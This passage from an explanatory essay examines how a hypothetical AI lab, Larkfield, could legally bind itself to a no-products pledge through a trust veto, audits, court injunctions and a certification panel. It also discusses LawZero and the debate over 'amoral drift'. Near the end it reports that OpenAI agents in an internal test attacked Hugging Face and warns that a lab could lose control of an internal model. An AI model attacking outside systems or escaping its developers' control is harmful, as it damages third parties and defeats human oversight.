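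The 85% vote mainly protects against weak trustees. But it would also let a chip supplier with 20% of the votes keep the ban in force against everybody else's wishes, and if the supplier also owned part of a rival lab, it might do so to keep Larkfield out of the market.

### Finding out in time to stop a launch

The trust can use its veto only on plans it knows about. Unlike Anthropic, Larkfield may not withhold anything that bears on the ban, even to protect a customer's confidentiality. The trustees must keep this information secret. Larkfield must also notify the trust as soon as it assigns staff to build something for outsiders.

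The auditor works for the trust. Every quarter it compares the list of approved testers with the records of who has used Larkfield's models, and it checks contracts and bank accounts for unexplained income. Suppose it finds 400 accounts at a drug company that is not on the list. The company is trying the model for free, so the financial checks alone would have missed the trial. An executive could still hide a trial by running a copy of the model on computers the auditor doesn't know about. To make that riskier, Larkfield lets any employee report a suspected breach directly to the trust.

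The trust can then ask Delaware's Court of Chancery for an injunction, a court order to stop the launch. It can sue as a shareholder, because the launch would exceed the company's powers, and under its contract with Larkfield. In that contract, Larkfield accepts that money could not repair the harm from a breach. This helps show a judge why damages would not be enough, but it does not settle the question.

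If the court finds a breach, the trust gains the right to elect a majority of Larkfield's directors for two years. This goes further than an injunction, which stops only one launch, because the new directors can dismiss the executives who planned it.

### Deciding that the goal has been met

The ban ends when a review panel certifies that Larkfield has built a safe superintelligence. Larkfield appoints two of the panel's seven members, the trust appoints three, and those five choose the other two. Certification requires five votes, so the trust's three appointees can block it by voting together, but Larkfield's two cannot.

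Nobody yet knows what tests the panel should use. Larkfield could write some today, but a model might pass them and still be dangerous, or fail them for reasons that no longer matter. The panel may therefore revise the tests with the trust's approval. A judge can read in the article exactly what Larkfield may not do, but the Release Date depends on the judgement of seven people, so the end of the ban is much less predictable than its beginning.

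### Lawful ways round the lock

The simplest way to end the ban is for the trustees and the holders of 85% of the votes to agree to repeal it. The lock doesn't prevent this, and a lock that did would keep the ban in force forever, even if it proved to be a mistake.

A merger needs the trust's consent, but a buyer could avoid a merger by purchasing shares directly from their owners. Even shareholders who care about the pledge might sell. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that a small shareholder does not feel responsible for a takeover that her few votes cannot decide. The ban would still bind Larkfield under its new owner, because the certificate would not have changed and the trust would still hold its share. But the buyer could choose the directors, cut the research budget and offer the researchers jobs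 elsewhere.

Part (b) of the article and the trust's veto restrict selling or licensing the technology, so the remaining gap is publication. If Larkfield published a complete method, anyone, including an investor, could build a product from the paper. Larkfield could forbid detailed papers, but other labs would then learn nothing from its safety research.

The founders could also start a sister company, Larkfield Applications, and own it themselves. The ban covers only companies that Larkfield controls, so the sister company could sell any product. It could not lawfully receive Larkfield's models, code or unpublished methods, but it could hire people who knew how to build similar ones.

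The lock does not protect the lab against a mass departure of staff, which OpenAI's employees threatened in 2023. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such people "superstakeholders" because they supply something the company cannot do without and also own a share of its future profits. The chapter counts Microsoft as another, since it supplied OpenAI with computing power as well as money. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders' profit motive but gave the same motive to people with far more leverage.

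One option in the chapter is to pay staff in shares whose number depends on safety results. Such awards usually run for about three years, so they would do little about a danger that might appear in 15 years. Whoever measured safety would also control everyone's pay. Paying only in cash would avoid the problem, but would add $1 billion to annual costs if Larkfield had 200 researchers who each expected $5 million a year.

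The chapter also proposes a low-interest loan that converts into shares if the company abandons its mission. Suppose Larkfield is worth $30 billion in total, including $2 billion it owes on such a loan, and the loan converts into 20% of the company if Larkfield releases a product. The existing shareholders' stake is worth $28 billion before a launch. Afterward they would own 80% of the company, so they would gain only if the launch raised Larkfield's total value above $35 billion. That would deter the launch of a small product but not one like ChatGPT. Larkfield would also need lenders willing to accept a low return for the sake of the mission, and the chapter identifies the shortage of such money as the main obstacle.

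The other unsolved problem is that investors could withhold the next round until the trust gives up its veto. Larkfield has two years of cash, and it can delay the trustees' choice between keeping the pledge and keeping the lab open by having investors commit in advance to several years of payments. It can also set aside enough money for an orderly closure, so that the trustees can refuse to give up the veto without causing chaos. If Larkfield went bankrupt instead, a court might sell its models to pay its creditors, and the trust's veto could be worth very little.

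### LawZero, a lab without shareholders

A founder can avoid having shareholders by setting up a nonprofit, as the Turing Award-winning AI researcher Yoshua Bengio did in Montreal with LawZero. Bengio's team incorporated it as a Canadian nonprofit in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*. At its launch, LawZero (2025) said it had chosen this form to be "insulated from market and government pressures". Bengio had told the Financial Times that he doubted commercial labs such as OpenAI would stay true to their original missions, as The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reported.

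LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to give truthful answers and have no goals of its own. LawZero has not pledged to release no products. In July 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) described its staff as developing "sellable products", although they had not decided what to sell. Their immediate aim was a tool that other companies could attach to their models as a guardrail. Catherine Saine, a vice-president, thought LawZero might eventually offer a whole new model as an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude.

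Being a nonprofit does seem to leave LawZero's managers free to want things that a chief executive with $7 billion of investors' money could hardly say they wanted. Sam Ramadori, the executive director, told Patriquin that the staff would open champagne if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

LawZero has far less money, though. It had raised just over US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. Canada is providing C$150 million and Germany €100 million (TVN24, *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*). Even 300 million US dollars would cover little more than a month of Larkfield's spending. LawZero had about 40 staff in July and hoped to reach 100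 within a year.

Bengio knew from the start that this might not be enough. He said in 2025 that a guardrail system must be at least as smart as the AI it monitors. He planned to prove the method first, then persuade "either donors or governments or AI labs" to pay for full-scale training, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. OpenAI's founders faced a similar shortage of money when they created a for-profit company.

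Government money also brings back one of the pressures LawZero wanted to avoid. The ministers who announced the grant talked about jobs, competitive industries and technological sovereignty as well as safety. Nothing suggests they have asked for a product, but a later minister might want something that Canadian or German companies could use.

LawZero's directors are its main safeguard. LawZero (2026) named six in January, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was appointed to Anthropic's trust six days later. The directors are supposed to protect the mission, and their priorities for the year also included raising funds. No known rule would stop them from approving a commercial model. To bind itself, a nonprofit would still need something like Larkfield's article and an outsider able to enforce it.

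### Whether company structure can withstand profit

Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. Managers expect that a buyer could take over the company and make it more profitable by dropping costly principles, so they drop them first to keep their jobs. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, applied the idea to AI companies in December 2023, two weeks after OpenAI's staff revolt.

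*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* extends the argument to private labs and concludes that the drift may be inevitable. It quotes Tallarita's view that catastrophic risks call for "extraordinary legal controls" of the kind governments use against nuclear proliferation. He thinks good corporate governance can help only "in the transitional phase".

Designers of these structures are more hopeful. Morley, Berger and Simmerman made their case for Anthropic's trust in October 2023, before either criticism appeared. They argued that the structure only has to steer the company's pursuit of profit, not defeat it, because Anthropic's founders see safety and commercial success as going together. This is a fair argument for a company that sells AI, but a lab that has promised to sell nothing cannot use it, because its structure has to hold when profit and the promise conflict.

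Other critics think these structures restrain investors too much. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people who want profits, then let "self-appointed" guardians decide how much profit to give up. The abstract, which LexBlog reproduces, identifies only one earlier company with such guardians, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever. Fried and Reiter conclude that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

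One failure is weak evidence, and the count depends on a narrow definition. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's board can also outvote investors, but the foundation owns 28% of the company and loses money when it makes a bad decision. Larkfield's trustees would have no such stake, so the objection applies to them. The written ban reduces the problem, since investors would know before they invested that Larkfield could sell nothing. They would not have to guess how much profit the trustees might sacrifice in a given year, though they would still have to guess when the panel would end the ban.

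Fan and Nguyen want lawmakers to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. A rule for everyone would at least keep a careful lab from being the only one to take on that burden. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, argues that corporate law already regulates AI, and points out that Musk and Altman fought over OpenAI's future by arguing about charitable purpose and corporate control. But the jury rejected Musk's claims as too late, so the case is better evidence that people use corporate law to argue about AI than that the law restrains a lab.

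A veto share can defeat any majority of shareholders, but it cannot make researchers stay or funds invest. So for a lab like Larkfield, the designers have the stronger case on votes, and the sceptics have the stronger case on staff and money.

### The case against binding a lab at all

The pledge may be wrong. Larkfield's founder made it before she knew how her technology would work or how long it would take. Sutskever now doubts parts of his plan. If Safe Superintelligence had a lock like Larkfield's, he would need consent to change the plan from people who might know less about the technology than he does.

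A lab without products also gives up public testing, as Patel pointed out to Sutskever. If it releases nothing until the end, everything its testers missed will surface at once, in its most powerful system, and lawmakers will have had no chance to respond to a weaker version first.

A ban on products also may not prevent harm from unreleased models. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal test, so a rule against releases would not have stopped them. Larkfield could comply fully with its article and still lose control of an internal model. And if Larkfield stayed out of the market while less careful labs sold their models, it might have little influence over how people used AI.

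The main reply is that a lab is a poor judge of when to abandon its own promise. A launch brings in money, pleases investors and raises the value of employees' shares. A founder under that pressure may sincerely conclude that releasing a product is also the safest course. She can still change her mind under the lock, but she must convince people who gain nothing from the launch. If her evidence is good, this should only delay the launch by some months.

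This reply works only if the trustees can say yes. Larkfield could let them approve a limited trial without ending the ban, such as one with 10,000 users for six months. The trial would be free, and Larkfield would publish the failures it found. This would give the founder much of what she needs if she wants to learn from users. If she loses interest when she hears that she can't charge for it, the trustees have some evidence that revenue was one of her reasons.

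A free trial can be very valuable to a lab, so charging nothing doesn't prove that the lab has no commercial motive. ChatGPT was free when it launched, and its popularity helped OpenAI raise billions. The limit of 10,000 users therefore matters more than the price. The trustees should expect Larkfield to ask for a higher limit shortly before its next funding round.
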